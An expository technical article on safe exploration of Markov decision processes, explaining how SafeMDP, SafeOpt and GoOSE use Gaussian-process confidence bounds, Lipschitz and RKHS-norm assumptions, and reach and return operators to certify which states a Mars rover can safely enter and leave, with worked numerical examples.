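# Safe exploration of Markov decision processes with Gaussian-process safety constraints

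## The problem of exploring when the safe states are unknown

A rover on unmapped terrain has to find out which ground is safe without driving onto unsafe ground. This is an instance of safe exploration, the problem of gathering information about an environment without taking any harmful step. The rover's software has a complete model of where each move leads, such as one square north, but no data on the heights of the squares, so it cannot determine which slopes would damage the vehicle. The Mars Science Laboratory, for example, can climb a slope of at most 30°. Operators on Earth respond too slowly to guide it around steeper slopes, because it travels up to 20 metres before it can obtain new instructions.

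Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, normally lets the agent accept any short-term loss for a long-term gain. This is unsuitable for a machine that a single error can wreck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm that treats safety as a hard constraint. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state or a state that has no safe way out. Three later algorithms, SafeExpOpt-MDP (2018), GoOSE (2019) and SNO-MDP (2020), add goals and rewards to much the same model of safety.

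### The environment and the aim

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for which state follows each action. SafeMDP assumes finitely many states and a known, deterministic rule, under which action a in state s leads to state f(s, a). The textbook MDP also has a reward r that the agent tries to maximise. Turchetta and colleagues instead use r(s) for the safety feature, an unknown number attached to each state, and a state is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h. Only r is uncertain. For the rover, f treats Mars as flat, as if the vehicle could drive from any square to any neighbouring one, and the unknown heights determine whether doing so is safe.

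The agent can measure the safety feature at its current state. Measurement t, taken at state s_t, returns y_t = r(s_t) + ω_t, where ω_t is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The index t counts measurements, not steps, and the agent usually takes many steps between measurements.

A slope that is too steep to climb may be safe to descend, so the rover's safety depends on the move as well as the square. To handle this, Turchetta and colleagues insert a state s_a between s and f(s, a) for each action a in state s. They attach the move's safety feature to s_a, whose only exit leads to f(s, a). The algorithm then runs unchanged on the larger MDP, and safety is still defined over states alone.

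The aim is to find all safely reachable states without a single violation. This excludes a level plateau behind an impassable ridge, since the rover would have to cross unsafe ground to get there, and the floor of a crater that the rover could enter but never leave. Noise imposes a further limit. After finitely many measurements, the agent can know r(s) only to within some accuracy ε, so it cannot certify a state whose safety would follow only from exact values. Exploration is complete, in Turchetta and colleagues' sense, if the agent certifies every state that knowledge up to ε could certify from its starting set, and certifies nothing beyond what exact knowledge would allow.

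### What the agent must have beforehand

The agent can measure a state's safety only by visiting it, and before the first measurement any state, including its current one, may be unsafe. SafeMDP therefore starts from a safe seed S_0, a set of states known in advance to be safe, meaning that each satisfies r(s) ≥ h. The agent must be able to reach every state in S_0 from every other without leaving S_0. A single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself.

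Knowing the seed S_0 is not enough for the agent to leave it safely. If r could take any value at any state, then whatever the agent had measured, some functions that fit the data would lie below h at the next unvisited state and others would lie above it. An agent that had to be safe in both cases could never leave S_0. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) met the same difficulty in a simpler setting in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and called the task hopeless without assumptions about the function. Exploration becomes possible if r is regular, meaning that similar states have similar values, as they mostly do on terrain except at features like cliff edges. A measurement at one state is then also evidence about its neighbours.

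### The Gaussian process model

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. On a finite set of states, it is a joint normal distribution with one variable per state, so it gives every state a predicted value and an uncertainty. A mean function, which SafeMDP sets to zero, and a kernel k(s, s′) specify it completely. The kernel is the covariance between the function values r(s) and r(s′), which is large for similar states and near zero for dissimilar ones.

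Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that the choice of kernel determines how smooth the functions are. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−d²/c), where d is the distance between two states and c is a constant, have derivatives of every order. Matérn kernels have an adjustable smoothness parameter and allow rougher functions.

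Measurements turn this prior distribution into a posterior one, which is again a GP. Write Y_t for the vector of the first t readings. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, state the posterior mean and variance at a state s as

μ_t(s) = k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ Y_t

σ_t²(s) = k(s, s) − k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(s)

Here k_t(s) is the vector of covariances between s and the measured states, K_t is the matrix of covariances among the measured states, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance, which describes the agent's remaining uncertainty, is the prior variance minus the part that the measurements account for. It depends on where the agent measured but not on the readings.

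For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to move, with prior variance 1, kernel exp(−d²/8), noise variance 0.01 and threshold h = 0. A state is certified if its mean minus two standard deviations is at least h. Before any measurement, the interval at every state runs from −2 to 2, so the prior certifies no states and the agent depends on its seed.

Now the agent measures a seed state s and reads 1.0. A neighbour at distance 1 has covariance exp(−1/8) ≈ 0.8825 with s, and the formulas reduce to

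mean = 0.8825 × 1.0 / 1.01 ≈ 0.874

variance = 1 − 0.8825² / 1.01 ≈ 0.229

The standard deviation is 0.478, which puts the lower bound at 0.874 − 0.957 ≈ −0.08. The agent may not enter the neighbour because this bound is below the threshold, even though the mean is well above it. If the agent had measured 1.2, the mean would be 1.05 with the same standard deviation, so the lower bound would be +0.09 and the agent could enter. The table shows three more variations.

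| Readings | State in question | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at s | distance 1 from s | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | no |
| 1.2 at s | distance 1 from s | 1.05 | 0.48 | +0.09 | yes |
| 1.2 at s | distance 2 from s | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.87 | no |
| endless readings at s, averaging 1.0 | distance 1 from s | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.06 | no |
| 1.0 at s and 1.0 one unit behind s | distance 1 from s | 0.79 | 0.34 | +0.11 | yes |

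The agent can certify states as safe only a short distance from its data, and repeating a measurement extends that distance little. Repeated measurements at s remove the noise, but most of the uncertainty about a neighbouring state comes from its distance from s. A single extra measurement on the opposite side of s from the neighbour helps more, even though it is further from the neighbour, because measurements at two states establish a trend and a function this smooth cannot depart from a trend quickly. The agent therefore has to move within its safe set to enlarge it.

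### How rough the safety feature may be

The GP describes a belief about the terrain, but the actual heights are fixed, and a guarantee should hold for them. Srinivas and colleagues analyze two cases. In the first, the function is drawn at random from the GP. In the second, it is an arbitrary fixed function that is not too complex relative to the kernel. SafeMDP's guarantee assumes the second case.

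The measure of complexity is the norm of the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different states, Σ_i c_i k(·, s_i), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(s_i, s_j), which grows with the function's size and roughness. With the kernel of the example and two states at distance 1, a safety feature equal to 1 at both states has weights of 0.53 each and a squared norm of 1.06. A feature equal to 1 at one state and −1 at the other has weights of 8.5 and −8.5 and a squared norm of 17.

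Turchetta and colleagues assume that the squared RKHS norm of r is bounded, ‖r‖_k² ≤ B. Requiring the norm to be finite adds no restriction here, because Sui and colleagues note that on a finite set this holds automatically for a broad class of kernels. The restriction comes from the size of B, and it is stronger than the GP model suggests. A function drawn at random from a GP prior over n states has a squared norm of n on average (if no state's value is fully determined by the others), so on a large map a moderate B rules out most of the functions the prior would generate. The mismatch is greater on an infinite domain, where a random draw falls outside the kernel's RKHS with probability one whenever that space has infinitely many dimensions, a known result that Kanagawa and colleagues review.

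SafeMDP makes a further assumption, Lipschitz continuity. For some constant L and some distance d between states,

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

for every pair of states. If r(s) is known to be 1 and L is 0.8, a state at distance 1 has a value of at least 0.2, with no probability involved. The two assumptions are related. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out the classic result that the RKHS norm is itself a Lipschitz constant if one measures distance by the kernel, as d_k(s, s′) = √(k(s, s) + k(s′, s′) − 2k(s, s′)). For the kernel of the example d_k is never more than half the ordinary distance, so a norm of 2 implies L = 1. The implication does not run backwards. A ridge with a sharp crest has a limited slope, but on continuous terrain it lies outside the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel, whose members are all infinitely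 differentiable.

Someone has to supply B and L before the agent moves, and this is probably the weakest point of the approach. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, know of no way to derive a numerical bound on the RKHS norm from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases. They also ran the algorithm of Sui and colleagues on a function from an RKHS, with an allowed failure probability of 1%. No run broke the safety constraint when the algorithm used the true norm, but 1,338 of 10,000 runs did when it used an understated norm of 2.5. Overstating the norm can make the intervals so wide that exploration stops. Fixing the interval at two standard deviations, as in the example above, voids the guarantee.

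Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on the Lipschitz constant L, which an engineer can at least interpret as a maximum rate of change. That seems right for a rover, but L is still hard to estimate from data because the measurements must themselves be safe. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that algorithms of this family cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they depend on a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly addresses this with an algorithm that over-estimates the norm instead of assuming a bound, and gives a safety proof. It also describes the Lipschitz constant as similarly hard to estimate.

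### From options to paths

SafeMDP takes most of this machinery from SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui and colleagues that already had the seed, the GP, the Lipschitz constant and a certified set that grows outwards from the seed. SafeOpt addresses a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a set of options and observes a noisy payoff. It looks for the best option without ever picking one whose payoff falls below a threshold. It was applied to film recommendation and to therapy for spinal cord injuries, where the options are settings of an implanted electrode array and a bad setting can hurt the patient. In the film application, for a user who had liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the threshold, while the fourth suggestion from an earlier GP method without a safety rule, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it.

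In a bandit problem, the agent can try any option at any time, whatever it tried before, so it can use any option it has certified as safe. In an MDP, the agent has to reach a state before it can measure anything there, and the only route may pass through states it has not certified. It may also reach a safe state and find no safe action to take. SafeMDP therefore drops the search for the best option and requires a state to have a safe way in and a safe way back. This requirement is close to the "ergodic" policies that Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012. For example, the floor of a crater can be level, with r(s) far above h. SafeOpt would be free to sample it, but a rover that did so could not leave the crater to sample anywhere else.

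## How a state is certified before it is entered

SafeMDP lets the agent travel to a new state only if the state passes two filters. The first uses the measurements to find states where the safety feature r is at least h, which form the certified set S_t. The second uses the known moves to keep only the certified states that the agent can both enter and leave safely. These form the safe ergodic set Ŝ_t, from which the agent picks its destinations. SafeMDP recomputes both sets before each measurement.

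### Confidence bounds that never loosen

Before measurement t the agent has t − 1 readings, and the GP gives each state the confidence interval

Q_t(s) = [μ_(t−1)(s) − √β_t · σ_(t−1)(s), μ_(t−1)(s) + √β_t · σ_(t−1)(s)]

The confidence factor β_t sets the width of the confidence interval. The earlier numerical example used an interval of two standard deviations on either side, which corresponds to β_t = 4.

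More data usually narrows these intervals, but an individual lower bound can still fall. In the earlier example, a reading of 1.2 at the seed state s gave its neighbour a lower bound of +0.09, just above the threshold of 0. Suppose the agent measures s again and reads 0.9. The average drops to 1.05 and the neighbour's lower bound drops to −0.03. An agent that used only the latest interval would withdraw the neighbour's certificate, possibly while standing there or relying on it for its return path.

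SafeMDP avoids this by intersecting each new interval with all the earlier ones:

C_t(s) = Q_t(s) ∩ C_(t−1)(s)

The starting interval C_0(s) is [h, ∞) for a state in the seed and the whole real line for any other state. The bounds l_t(s) and u_t(s) are the lower and upper ends of C_t(s). In the example, the first reading gives the neighbour the interval [0.09, 2.01] and the second gives [−0.03, 1.87], so the agent keeps their intersection, [0.09, 1.87], and the neighbour stays certified.

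Intersecting the intervals disregards any later drop in the lower bound, but this adds no risk if β_t is large enough. Turchetta and colleagues choose β_t so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value r(s) lies in the interval Q_t(s) for all states and all t at once. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. When this holds, the true value also lies in the intersection. If the intersection were empty, at least one interval must have missed the true value, most likely because the norm bound B is too small or the noise model is wrong.

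The lower bounds can therefore only rise and the upper bounds can only fall, so neither S_t nor Ŝ_t ever loses a state. This means a way back that existed when the agent entered a state still exists later.

In the first iteration the agent has no readings, and its only useful information is that the seed states have r(s) ≥ h. This is not enough to certify any other state, so the agent has to take its first measurement inside the seed.

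### The certified set

A state s enters the certified set if some state s′ that was already in the safe ergodic set is safe by a wide enough margin:

S_t = { s : l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝ_(t−1) }

By Lipschitz continuity, r(s) is at least r(s′) − L·d(s, s′), and with high probability r(s′) is at least l_t(s′). So if l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, then r(s) ≥ h with high probability. A state is at distance zero from itself, so members of Ŝ_(t−1) can also certify themselves.

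Equivalently, the rule certifies every state within a distance of (l_t(s′) − h)/L from each s′, and S_t is the union of these discs. If the lower bound at s′ is 0.8, the threshold is 0 and L is 1, the radius is 0.8, so on a grid with squares one unit apart the agent could not certify any neighbour from s′. Halving L would double the radius to 1.6.

The agent's progress is therefore very sensitive to L. The benchmark study *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) computed L for SafeOpt from the test functions themselves, which a real agent could not do because it does not know the function. The study warns that its results are favourable for this reason. A smaller L could lead to more safety violations, and a larger one could slow the search or leave it stuck in one area.

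This rule uses the GP to compute lower bounds at states the agent can already visit, and only the Lipschitz constant L to extend those bounds to states outside that set. In the earlier numerical example, the agent instead certified a neighbour from the GP's interval at the neighbour itself. SafeMDP uses this second rule in its experiments but not in its theory.

### A way in and a way back

The certified set takes no account of how the agent moves. To bring in the moves, Turchetta and colleagues define two operations on sets of states. The first adds every state that the agent can reach from a set X in one move:

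R^reach(X) = X ∪ { s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in X and some action a }

The second adds every state in a set S from which one move leads into X:

R^ret(S, X) = X ∪ { s in S : f(s, a) is in X for some action a }

X is where the agent wants to return to, and S contains the states it may use on the way. A return trip may need several moves, so one applies the operation repeatedly:

R_n^ret(S, X) = R^ret(S, R_(n−1)^ret(S, X)), with R_1^ret = R^ret

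After n passes, the result consists of X and the states in S from which X can be reached in at most n moves, staying in S until the arrival in X. The limit, R̄^ret(S, X), contains every state with such a route of any length.

A backward graph search computes the limit. It starts from X and follows the moves in reverse, adding predecessors that belong to S, until a pass adds nothing. Every pass except the last adds at least one state, so the search ends within |𝒮| passes, where 𝒮 is the set of all states in the MDP. Turchetta and colleagues get the same bound by considering routes. A route that visits a state twice contains a loop that the agent can leave out, so no state needs a return route longer than |𝒮| moves. The released code also searches backward. SafeMDP's *API Documentation* lists a function for the returnable set that takes the graph of moves and a copy with its arrows reversed.

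The safe ergodic set contains the states that meet all three conditions:

Ŝ_t = S_t ∩ R^reach(Ŝ_(t−1)) ∩ R̄^ret(S_t, Ŝ_(t−1)), with Ŝ_0 = S_0

A new state can join the safe ergodic set Ŝ_t only if it is certified, the agent can reach it in one move from the previous safe ergodic set, and the agent can return from it to that set through certified states. The agent only needs a route back to the previous set because each state there has a route to the set before it, and so on back to the seed. By the same argument, the agent can reach each state in Ŝ_t from the seed. Since all seed states are connected to each other, the agent can travel between any two states in Ŝ_t without leaving the certified set S_t.

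Checking safety and movement in separate filters saves a lot of computation. Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier method for ergodic policies solves a large linear program at every time step, which Turchetta and colleagues describe as demanding even for small state spaces. SafeMDP only compares numbers and searches a graph.

Later algorithms kept this design. SNO-MDP, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), uses the same two sets, named S_t⁻ and 𝒳_t⁻. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) keeps SafeMDP's symbols and its definition of the reachable set, but changes the certification to handle safety that varies over time.

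### A six-state example

Consider six states on a line, with A at position 0, B at 1, C at 2, E at −1, G at −2 and F at −3. The threshold is h = 0, the Lipschitz constant is L = 1, and the seed is {A}. Suppose that readings taken at A before exploration began have already given it a lower bound of l_1(A) = 2.2. The possible moves are

- A→A, A→B, B→C and C→A
- A→E, E→F, F→G and G→A

The positions determine how similar two states are, which matters for certification. Where the agent can move is independent of these positions. For instance, E and G are only one unit apart, but no move leads from E to G.

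| State | Lower limit on r, from A | In S_1 | One move from A | Certified way back to A | In Ŝ_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | yes | yes | already there | yes |
| B | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | yes | yes | B→C→A | yes |
| C | 2.2 − 2 = 0.2 | yes | no | C→A | no |
| E | 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 | yes | yes | none | no |
| F | 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 | no | no | not considered | no |
| G | 2.2 − 2 = 0.2 | yes | no | G→A | no |

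The first filter gives S_1 = {A, B, C, E, G}. The backward search then starts from A. Its first pass adds C and G, which each have a move to A, and its second pass adds B, which has a move to C. The third pass adds nothing. The search never adds E because E's only move leads to F, which has no certificate.

Combining this with the one-move condition leaves Ŝ_1 = {A, B} and excludes three certified states. E is excluded because it is a dead end, and C only because it is two moves away. The agent could easily return from G, but the only route there is A→E→F→G, which passes through the uncertified state F.

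B passes even though its way back runs through C, which is not in Ŝ_1. Turchetta and colleagues contradict themselves about where the agent should plan its path. In the algorithm box, the agent plans the shortest path within S_t, but in the accompanying text it plans the path within Ŝ_t, and they say that such a path must exist. The text is wrong, because there is no path from B to A within Ŝ_1 = {A, B}. The formal proof guarantees a path only within S_t, which agrees with the box.

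The error would do no harm in this example, because C joins the safe ergodic set in the next iteration, before the agent has to leave B. But if the way back had one more state, B→C→D→A, with D also certified, the second iteration would add C but not D, and an agent at B would find no path to A within Ŝ_2. Planning in S_t avoids this and is no less safe, since every state in S_t is certified. The agent also cannot get trapped on such a path, because it can leave any state on the path by following the rest of it.

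More measurements may let the agent enter the other branch. To certify F, which is at distance 3 from A, the agent needs a lower bound of at least 3 at A. If it gets one, E has the certified way back E→F→G→A and joins the safe ergodic set. But as long as the confidence intervals are correct, the lower bound cannot exceed the true value, so if r(A) is 2.5, no number of measurements will certify F from A. Measuring at B or C does not help, because they are further from F and the Lipschitz condition prevents their values from being high enough to make up for the extra distance. E then never joins the safe ergodic set, even if F is safe. SafeMDP's guarantee of complete exploration does not cover such states.

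### One pass or many

The agent admitted C only in the second iteration, although it needed no new information to do so. SafeMDP runs its two filters once per iteration, so the safe ergodic set can grow by only one move at a time. The agent also takes a measurement in each iteration, so the delay in admitting C led to an extra measurement.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) removes the delay with GoOSE, which applies the filters repeatedly to their own output until the set stops growing, and only then takes a measurement. In the example, the first pass gives {A, B}. The second pass starts from {A, B} and adds C, which is now one move away. If the GP's bounds at B and C certify no further states, a third pass adds nothing, and the pessimistic safe set (GoOSE's name for the safe ergodic set) is {A, B, C}.

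The difference grows with the length of the path. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of a chain of m states in which the lower bound at each state certifies the next. SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations to admit the whole chain, and GoOSE needs one. They add that both methods eventually reach the same set, within the theory's worst-case limit on measurements. For a physical robot, GoOSE's version still seems clearly better, since another pass takes a little computing and another measurement may require a long drive.

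Repetition has two further advantages. The first is that, once the certified set has stopped growing, it makes no difference whether the agent plans paths within that set or within the safe ergodic set. The certified set then contains every state on a certified route between two of its members, because each such state has a certified way in and a certified way back.

A program that followed SafeMDP's algorithm box literally could also stop too soon. The box ends exploration when no state in Ŝ_t is both uncertain enough to be worth measuring and able to certify something new. In the example, suppose the upper bound at A is 2.8 and the upper bound at B is below 4. Neither state could certify F, the only state without a certificate, so the algorithm stops in its first iteration with Ŝ_1 = {A, B}, even though the agent should also find C at any accuracy ε below 0.2. The theorem about complete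 exploration is unaffected, because it describes how the sets grow if the iterations continue. Repeating the filters until the set stops growing, and only then deciding whether to stop, fixes the problem.

GoOSE's own definitions need a correction, however. Its appendix replaces SafeMDP's one-move condition with a multi-step version, which it prints as

R_n^reach(X) = R^reach(R_(n−1)^reach(X))

This formula does not confine the path to certified states. Starting from A, the limit contains all six states, including G, which the agent can reach only through F. G also has a certificate and a certified way back, so it meets every condition, and a single pass gives {A, B, C, G}. An agent that chose to go to G would either find no certified path or, if its planner did not check for one, drive through F.

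This is almost certainly a slip in the definition and not a flaw in the idea. An illustration in the main text of Turchetta and colleagues' GoOSE paper shows a state in exactly G's position and excludes it on the ground that no safe path leads there. The repair is to give the reach operator the same restriction as the return operator:

R^reach(S, X) = X ∪ { s in S : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in X and some action a }

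R_n^reach(S, X) = R^reach(S, R_(n−1)^reach(S, X))

With S = S_1 and X = {A}, the first pass gives {A, B, E} and the second adds C. The search then stops because E leads only to F. Of the states found, only A, B and C also have a certified way back.

The restricted operator gives the same final set as repeating SafeMDP's one-move condition. Suppose one certified path leads from the current set to a state s, and another leads from s back to the set. Every state on the path to s can return to the set by continuing through s. The first state on that path is one move from the set, so the one-move condition admits it, then the second, and so on up to s. The repair should also leave GoOSE's proofs intact, since they rely only on the reach operator giving larger outputs for larger input sets, which it still does.

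The released SafeMDP code appears to use the restricted form already. According to its documentation, the *reachable_set* function computes the "safe, reachable set" from a list of initial safe states, on a graph where each move is labeled safe or unsafe.

### Safety that depends on the action

When safety depends on the move, SafeMDP applies the same filters to the extra states s_a described earlier, called action-states. Certifying s_a means certifying the move a from s. The action-state has a way back only if the agent can get back from f(s, a), the state where the move ends.

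A crater shows how the two filters work together. Rolling down from the rim is safe, so the action-state for the descent is certified, and the level floor may be too, but the action-states for climbing out are not. The backward search starts from the rim and finds no certified move up from the floor, so it never reaches the floor or the action-state for the descent. The rover therefore stays on the rim, even though the descent would have been safe.

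The larger MDP has one state for each original state and one for each action in that state, so a rover with four moves needs five entries per square. The documentation of SafeMDP's *compute_true_S_hat* describes this table as having a row for each state and one more column than there are actions. SafeMDP's *link_graph_and_safe_set* gives each move in the graph the safety label from the matching entry of such a table. Each physical move becomes two moves in the larger MDP, first to the action-state and then to the next square. SafeMDP's single pass therefore adds a square to the safe ergodic set one iteration after the move that leads to it, while GoOSE's repetition can add both in the same iteration.

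The GP now has to predict the safety of moves. In the rover's case, Turchetta and colleagues put the GP on the heights H and define the safety feature of a move from s to s′ as H(s) − H(s′). A climb makes this negative and a descent makes it positive, so with a negative threshold h only a climb can be too steep. Differences of jointly normal heights are also jointly normal, and the covariance between the move from s to s′ and the move from q to q′ follows from the kernel for heights:

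k(s, q) − k(s, q′) − k(s′, q) + k(s′, q′)

The code includes a kernel for this purpose, called DifferenceKernel, which gives a much narrower interval than subtracting two separate confidence intervals. With the kernel of the earlier example, exp(−d²/8), and no data, each height has an interval of ±2 at two standard deviations. Subtracting one interval from the other would give ±4 for the difference between two neighbouring squares at distance 1. The difference itself has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.8825 ≈ 0.235, which gives ±0.97. Errors in the estimated heights of neighbouring squares are probably similar, so they mostly cancel when one height is subtracted from the other.

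### Measuring distance with the kernel

SafeMDP needs both a norm bound B and a Lipschitz constant L, while GoOSE needs only the norm bound. GoOSE uses the kernel distance d_k introduced earlier. The RKHS norm is a Lipschitz constant with respect to d_k, so if B bounds the norm, L can be set to B. GoOSE's main text bounds the norm, but SafeMDP bounds the squared norm, so in SafeMDP's notation the constant is √B.

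A rule based on kernel distance can certify slightly more than a rule based on ordinary distance whose constant L is derived from the same norm bound. For the example kernel, a norm of at most 2 implies L = 1. A reading of 1.2 at s gives a lower bound of 0.989 there, again at two standard deviations. For a neighbour at distance 1, the ordinary rule gives a lower bound of 0.989 − 1 = −0.011. The kernel distance between the two states is 0.485, so the kernel rule gives 0.989 − 2 × 0.485 = +0.019 and narrowly certifies the neighbour, which the ordinary rule narrowly fails to do.

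The kernel distance also limits how far one state can certify another. With a prior variance of 1, a function whose norm is at most B never exceeds B at any state, so a correct lower bound at s′ is at most B. With h = 0, certification requires l_t(s′) ≥ B·d_k(s, s′), so the kernel distance must be at most 1. The two states must therefore have a covariance of at least 0.5, which for the example kernel means an ordinary distance of at most about 2.35. The agent has to move before it can certify anything further away, however good the readings at s′ are.

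Computing L from B leaves one fewer number to supply, but it makes the whole certificate depend on B. If B is too small, the confidence intervals are too narrow and the certified radius is too large, and both errors make the agent more likely to enter unsafe states. A separate value of L, based on knowledge of the terrain, would not be affected by an error in B. The dependence on B is a serious disadvantage because Fiedler and colleagues found no realistic way to derive a norm bound from prior knowledge.

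### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

In practice, many users drop the Lipschitz constant from the certification rule and read the answer off the GP:

S_t = { s : l_t(s) ≥ h }

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removed the Lipschitz constant L from SafeOpt to tune a flying robot, and Fiedler and colleagues note that several popular variants of SafeOpt use no Lipschitz bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which the GoOSE paper credits for this practice, still defines its safe set with L in the theory. SafeMDP and GoOSE also use L for certification in their theory but not in their experiments. On Mars terrain, SafeMDP certifies moves from the GP intervals and uses L only to decide which measurements could enlarge the certified set. GoOSE's experiments do not use L at all, because it is hard to estimate for an unknown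 function.

The simpler rule does not weaken the safety guarantee. If r(s) lies in all of its confidence intervals, then l_t(s) ≥ h implies r(s) ≥ h. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) states a lemma that, given a correct norm bound and noise model, with probability at least 1 − δ every point its rule ever certifies is safe. The Lipschitz constant L matters more for exploration than for safety. SafeMDP's definition of complete exploration uses L to determine which states the agent should eventually certify, and without L it is harder to tell whether a measurement at one state could certify another.

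Neither rule always certifies more than the other. In the earlier example, readings of 1.0 at s and one unit behind it gave the neighbour in front a GP lower bound of +0.11, because together they establish a trend. The Lipschitz rule cannot use that trend, so the second reading only raises the lower bound at s from 0.79 to 0.80. With L = 1, the neighbour at distance 1 remains uncertified. When L is small, the Lipschitz rule can certify more. After a single reading of 1.2 at s, the GP lower bound at distance 2 is −0.87, but with L = 0.4 the Lipschitz rule certifies every state within distance 2.47. An engineer who knows the terrain is gentle therefore loses useful information by dropping L. An agent could also accept a state if either rule certifies it, since both are valid under SafeMDP's assumptions.

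Certifying a state from the GP alone depends entirely on the confidence intervals. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that in practice these depend on the choice of kernel, the calibration of its parameters, and whether the assumptions about the norm and the noise hold. Most applications, including SafeMDP's terrain test and GoOSE's experiments, weaken the intervals further by fixing β_t at a small constant, because the theoretical value makes the agent too cautious.

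Intersecting the intervals is also harder to justify with a fixed β_t. The intersection is harmless if all the intervals are correct at once. But if each interval has its own small chance of error, a mistaken certificate becomes permanent, because the intersection keeps the highest lower bound the GP has produced. The alternative is to use only the latest interval. Turchetta and colleagues seem to have done this in the terrain test, since their description refers to Q_t and not C_t. Mistaken certificates can then be corrected, but correct ones can also disappear, including those on the agent's way back. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* keeps every point it has certified, which suits its setting because it has no paths to protect and its β_t is meant to hold for all iterations at once. For a rover with a fixed β_t, the better compromise may be to let new evidence rule out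 a state as a destination but keep the route home open, although a route through that state would still be risky.

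## How SafeMDP chooses what to measure, and its test on Mars terrain

On a large map, the safe ergodic set Ŝ_t can contain thousands of possible destinations. Each measurement may require a drive, so SafeMDP considers only states whose measurement could certify more states as safe, and picks the most uncertain of them.

### One iteration

In iteration t, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It updates the confidence bounds, the certified set S_t and the safe ergodic set Ŝ_t.
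2. It finds the expanders G_t, which are the states s in Ŝ_t with u_t(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for at least one state s′ outside S_t.
3. It picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, w_t(s) = u_t(s) − l_t(s), as its target s_t.
4. It travels to s_t by the shortest path within S_t, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths in a graph.
5. It measures the safety feature there and updates the GP with the reading y_t.
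6. It stops if there are no expanders, or if every expander's interval has a width of at most ε.

The expander test applies the certification rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one. A state s certifies every state within a distance of (l_t(s) − h)/L, and could at best certify every state within (u_t(s) − h)/L. If an uncertified state lies between these two distances, measuring at s may be worthwhile. The measurement may still certify no new states, because r(s) may be too low and because one noisy reading rarely raises the lower bound to the old upper bound.

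A state that fails the expander test never needs retesting, because its upper bound can only fall and the set of uncertified states can only shrink. New expanders therefore come only from states that have just joined Ŝ_t.

For example, an agent is on square 4 of a corridor whose squares are one unit apart, with h = 0 and L = 1. It can move one square in either direction. Squares 0 to 4 are in the safe ergodic set, while squares 5 and beyond are uncertified.

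| Square | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Distance to square 5 | Upper bound minus distance | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5 | −1.8 | no |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4 | −1.0 | no |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3 | −0.8 | no |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.3 | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | yes |

The agent goes back one square and measures at square 3. Suppose this narrows the interval there to [1.3, 1.9]. The upper bound is now too low to certify square 5 from a distance of 2, so the agent permanently rules out square 3 as a candidate for measurement and turns to square 4. If measurements there raise the lower bound to 1.05, square 5 is certified as safe. Since the agent can also drive in and back out, square 5 joins the safe ergodic set.

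Square 4 was more likely to succeed than square 3 from the start. It certifies square 5 if square 4's value is above 1, and two thirds of its interval lies above 1. Square 3 needs a value above 2, and only the top fifth of its interval is that high. SafeMDP picked square 3 because it ranks expanders by uncertainty and ignores how likely they are to succeed. Turchetta and colleagues justify this by the information gained, since a single noisy reading is most informative where uncertainty is highest. The rule sends the agent on some detours, but it also ensures that no expander stays uncertain forever, which the proof of complete exploration requires.

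The stopping rule matches the definition of complete exploration. If a state is not an expander, even its exact value would not certify any new state as safe. If it is an expander with an interval no wider than ε, its lower bound is within ε of the true value, so it already certifies everything that knowing the value to within ε could certify. The printed algorithm runs the stopping test after the drive and the measurement. An agent that followed it literally would make one last unnecessary trip and measurement, or look for a target when there are no expanders to choose from. Running the test before the agent sets off avoids both problems.

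### Uncertain states that lead nowhere

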